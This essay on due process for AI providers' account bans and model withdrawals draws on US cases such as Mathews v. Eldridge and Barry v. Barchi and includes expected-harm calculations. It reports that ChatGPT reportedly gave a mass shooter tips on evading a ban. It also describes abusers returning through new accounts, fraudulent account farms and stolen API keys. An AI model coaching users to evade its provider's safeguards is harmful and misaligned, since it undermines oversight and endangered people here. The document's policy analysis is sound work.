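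Other banned users change providers. OpenAI banned the people behind an operation it called A2Z, and later linked them to a campaign that Anthropic had found on Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some actors use different models at different stages of the same operation, so a ban by one company may interrupt only part of it.

Some operators plan for bans by treating accounts as disposable. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes malware developers who signed up with temporary email addresses and used ChatGPT for one-off sessions. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models. CyberScoop reports that they used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and made nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak.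 Banning one account would have cut that traffic by about 0.03% on average.

One person who returned to ChatGPT after a ban later killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025, and the company banned it after a human review. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not seen the credible and imminent planning the company then required before contacting the police. She added that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under its newer rules. WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the police named her.

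OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter but didn't tell the police, and it didn't recognise her when she came back. Nothing in the company's account suggests that a hearing or an appeal prevented it from doing either. People also don't need a detailed ban notice to learn how to return. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that ChatGPT reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban.

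None of these threat reports gives the rate at which banned users return. OpenAI writes that scammers "very often" try to restart, but gives no figure. The rate can't be calculated from the known cases, because the reports don't include people who return unnoticed or people who give up. A provider could at least publish how many of the accounts it banned for serious abuse were linked to a new account within six months.

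The evidence shows that bans work best on people who obey them. Professional criminals open another account instead of waiting for an answer as an innocent customer would, so refusing to hear appeals would do little to stop them. It would do more to stop someone like the man in *Doe v. OpenAI*, who appealed and, by Doe's account, regained access the day after the ban.

### The balancing test

American courts usually decide how much procedure a government decision needs by applying the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the affected person's interest and the risk of error against the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure. The test doesn't bind AI providers, but they face the same trade-off.

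Eldridge was a disabled worker who lost his Social Security benefits in 1972. He argued that officials should have held a hearing first, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* required for people on welfare. The Court weighed:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, and how much extra procedure would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

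Eldridge lost. Disability benefits don't depend on being poor, so the Court thought waiting for a hearing would usually do less harm than in *Goldberg*. The decisions relied mainly on doctors' written reports. Hearings for everyone would also cost money, which the Court warned "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court decided only that a full hearing could come after the government stopped Eldridge's disability payments. He had far more procedural protection than most banned users do, which matters if a provider cites the case as a reason to skip hearings. Before stopping his payments, officials sent him a letter with their reasons and invited him to reply. A claimant's representative could also see everything the agency had relied on. After the cutoff, Eldridge could have had a full hearing and then gone to court, and he would have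 received back payments if he had won.

The Court also considered how often officials reversed their own decisions. The parties' figures ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted, and the Court treated them as relevant but not decisive. Anthropic's overturned bans likewise look common as a share of appeals but rare as a share of all bans.

The test has no common scale for comparing a family's income with an agency's budget. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Mathews v. Eldridge Test* notes that the test's undefined terms allow many interpretations, though supporters like the flexibility. Averages can also hide serious losses. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed. Most people could manage a week without a chatbot, but a freelance programmer might lose a client in that time.

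Providers that applied the test themselves would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be weighing their own costs against someone else's loss, whereas in *Mathews* a court weighed the two.

### Suspending first and hearing later

The U.S. Supreme Court has allowed officials to act immediately in urgent cases, provided that they have good grounds and a prompt review follows. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness-racing trainer whom New York had suspended for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. He said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the Court held that the state could rely on its testing official's word and suspend him without a formal hearing first. However, it found the suspension unconstitutional because the law set no deadline for a hearing afterwards, so he could easily have served the whole suspension before the state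 had to prove anything. An AI provider creates a similar problem if it bans someone for a week and takes a month to read the appeal.

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a much longer wait. Regulators had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. By law he could get a hearing within 30 days of asking and a decision within another 60. The Court accepted this because the public needed to trust its banks and an independent body had already found probable cause. It reasoned similarly in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), holding that an arrest and criminal charges gave enough assurance to suspend a public employee without pay before any hearing.

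AI providers rarely have evidence as independent as an indictment. Classifier scores come from the provider's own software, and even careful investigators work for the company. Under the reasoning of these cases, such evidence is enough to start an urgent suspension but not to continue it for three months without a review.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when a provider should wait and when it should act first. The numbers are invented.

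Suppose a flag has a 90% chance of being correct. A wrongful ban harms the user by 1 unit a day, and real abuse harms its victims by 20 units a day. The provider can hold a two-day hearing while the account stays open, or ban the user immediately and review the ban later.

Suppose a user is 90% likely to be abusive, and a day of abuse does 20 times as much harm as a day of wrongful ban. If the provider holds a hearing before the ban, the abuse can continue for two more days, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 20 × 2 = 36. Banning first is clearly better under these assumptions, because even if an innocent user waits 14 days for a review, the expected harm is only 0.1 × 1 × 14 = 1.4.

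Now suppose the abuse costs only 0.2 units a day, as a little spam might.

| | Abuse costs 20 a day | Abuse costs 0.2 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-day hearing before the ban | 36 | 0.36 |
| Immediate ban, review after 14 days | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Immediate ban, review after 2 days | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For minor abuse, holding a hearing before a ban is better than banning first with a slow review, but slightly worse than banning first with a fast one. A provider that wants to ban people first for minor offences therefore has to answer appeals within days. If the review takes 14 days, the hearing is better whenever the abuse does less than about 0.78 units of harm a day.

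The result also depends on how accurate the flags are. If a third of flags are wrong, as in the earlier example about detectors, the expected harm from a flag for minor abuse is about 0.27 with a hearing before any ban and about 0.67 with an immediate ban and a two-day review. Holding the hearing first is then better even if the provider reviews bans quickly.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

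- The hearing and the review always reach the right answer.
- Every wrongly banned user gets a review.
- Each day does the same amount of harm.
- Staff time costs nothing.
- A ban stops the abuse completely.

The evidence on returning users contradicts the last assumption, but this makes little difference for serious abuse. At 20 units a day, banning first is still better if the ban prevents more than about 4% of the harm that would otherwise occur during the two-day hearing.

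The most questionable step is putting both harms on one scale. Somebody has to decide that two days of fraud do as much harm as 40 days without a chatbot, and a provider that wanted to avoid hearings could give the abuse a higher number.

### Restoring the wrong account

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they restore 5% of the abusive accounts, and each one does 20 units of harm a day for ten more days before the provider catches it again. This adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 × 10 = 9 units, so the total harm under an immediate ban with a 14-day review rises from 1.4 to 10.4.

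That is still better than allowing no appeals. If a wrongly banned user lost 1 unit a day for a year, the expected loss without review would be 0.1 × 365 = 36.5 units. Reviewers would have to restore nearly 20% of abusive accounts before appeals did more harm than good. For abuse that does 200 units of harm a day, however, that threshold drops to about 2%.

These limits assume that every abusive user appeals. The real danger is probably lower because most banned users never appeal, but it could be higher for the worst offenders, who may have the most convincing cover stories.

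Taking longer over a decision can be worthwhile when the accusation is serious. Suppose reviewers restore 5% of abusive accounts when they decide in two days, but only 1% when they take 14. If abuse causes 20 units of harm a day, the slower review prevents 7.2 units of that harm and causes innocent users 1.2 units. If abuse causes only 0.2 units a day, the slower review prevents just 0.07 units and harms innocent users as much as before. The Court made a similar point in *Mallen*, writing that the public interest in a correct decision weighed against rushing.

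### Four kinds of cutoff

The calculation supports different procedures for serious threats and ordinary violations. Identity disputes also need their own rules, because the provider may be punishing the wrong person, and so do model withdrawals, because they affect people whom nobody has accused. The deadlines in the table are judgement calls.

| | First step | Notice | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
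| Severe threat | Suspend immediately | The same day, naming the offence | A person checks within a day, without waiting for an appeal; two reviewers decide within 14 days |
| Ordinary violation | Warn the user or restrict one feature | Before any ban, identifying the conduct | A week to reply; if the provider bans first, a decision within two days |
| Disputed identity | Replace the key or lock the login | Sent to contact details the owner confirmed earlier | A decision within two days of receiving proof |
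| Model withdrawal | The narrowest restriction that removes the danger | To every user, months ahead unless there is an emergency | Consultation beforehand; in an emergency, a new decision every week |

**Severe threats** include attacks on computer systems, help with weapons and credible threats to a person. Because even a short delay can be disastrous, the provider should suspend the user first, then check for obvious mistakes within a day. In the imaginary case of Marta, the nurse, someone who read her whole conversation would probably see that she was writing a leaflet.

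Restoring access should be harder than confirming the suspension. Two people, at least one with the relevant expertise, should have to agree to restore it after looking at the whole account and any reports from victims. If the police ask the provider to delay telling the user, the provider should need a judge's approval.

A provider might label every violation severe so that it could always ban first. The check within a day should therefore cover the severity label as well as the facts. If the violation was not severe, the user should get access back while the provider decides what to do. The provider should also publish how many severe labels its reviewers reject.

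Ordinary violations rarely call for an immediate ban. A partial restriction often works better than either option in the worked example. Suppose a provider blocks only a suspected spammer's bulk requests, and this harms an innocent user by 0.1 units a day. If the restriction stops the spam, the expected harm over 14 days is 0.1 × 0.1 × 14 = 0.14. That is less than the expected harm from a hearing or from a ban with a two-day review, so the provider doesn't have to rush its decision.

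**Disputed identity** covers bans over location or linked accounts, as well as cases of theft. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic customers. The hacker's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with those of the real owners. In another case, attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks. Banning the owners' accounts would have punished the victims of the theft. Replacing a stolen key stops the thief without cutting off the owner.

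Providers shouldn't rely too much on documents when users accused of cybercrime appeal. One group in Anthropic's report used automated tools to get past identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces. It also sent victims to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service, then took over the verified session. A utility bill may be enough to settle where a user lives, but passing an identity check shouldn't clear someone accused of hacking a bank.

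Withdrawing a model harms innocent people even when the danger is real. If a million legitimate users each lose 1 unit a day, the total loss is a million units a day, however accurate the provider's fears are. The withdrawal is justified only if the danger is at least that large. In many cases the provider could instead block one kind of request for everyone, as Anthropic eventually did with Fable 5. When a company retires an old model for business reasons, there is no emergency, so it can give months of notice and help people move their work.

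### Evidence the user can't see

When a provider keeps its evidence secret, such as links between accounts or a tip from another company, the user can't test whether that evidence supports the accusation. Someone who doesn't work for the provider should read the full file on the user's behalf.

An independent reader matters most for long suspensions. In *Barchi*, the word of New York's testing official was enough for a brief suspension, and in *Mallen* the independent grand jury helped justify a much longer one. By analogy, a provider's own investigator could justify the first two weeks. To keep the user out longer on secret evidence, the provider should need an independent reader to confirm that the file supports the accusation.

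Whoever reviews the file needs the full evidence, which Appeals Centre Europe often lacks, and the power to question the investigators. If the provider refuses to show the file, it should lose the case. For accusations of the most dangerous conduct, however, the account could stay closed while a court decides whether the provider must hand the file over.

Outsiders can examine detection methods without the methods being made public. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI agreed to give the Canadian government a report on its new systems for finding repeat offenders. The minister said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the report, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Because the institute would assess the system as a whole, its review wouldn't tell individual users whether they had been wrongly linked to someone else. But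 it could find out how often that happens, and the same experts could train the people who read individual files.

### Does procedure only make power look legitimate?

A sceptic could say that these procedures make bans look fair while leaving the provider in charge. It still writes the rules, decides what counts as severe and chooses who reads most of the appeals. Users who go through a polite and orderly process may be less likely to complain, even when the outcome is wrong.

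There is a lot of truth in this. The worked example assumes that a user either did something wrong or didn't, and that a reviewer can find out which. Fair procedures are good at correcting mistakes about what a user did but, as with Windsurf, they help much less when the problem is the rule itself or the provider's motive.

The American cases also offer weak grounds for trusting providers. In *Mathews* the Court gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgement of the officials Congress had put in charge of benefits. In *Mallen* it relied on Congress's view that banks sometimes needed urgent protection. No legislature has given Anthropic or OpenAI a similar task, so their claims about what safety requires deserve less deference.

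But procedure can sometimes expose a bad rule if someone outside the organisation has the power to act on what it reveals. An earlier version of the law in *Mallen* let regulators suspend an indicted bank officer without any hearing. An Illinois bank president challenged his suspension, and in 1976 a federal court ruled that he was entitled to a prompt hearing and noted that the law set no real standard for the regulators' decision. Two years later Congress added a hearing and a standard. The bank president couldn't have won those changes by appealing to the regulators who had suspended him.
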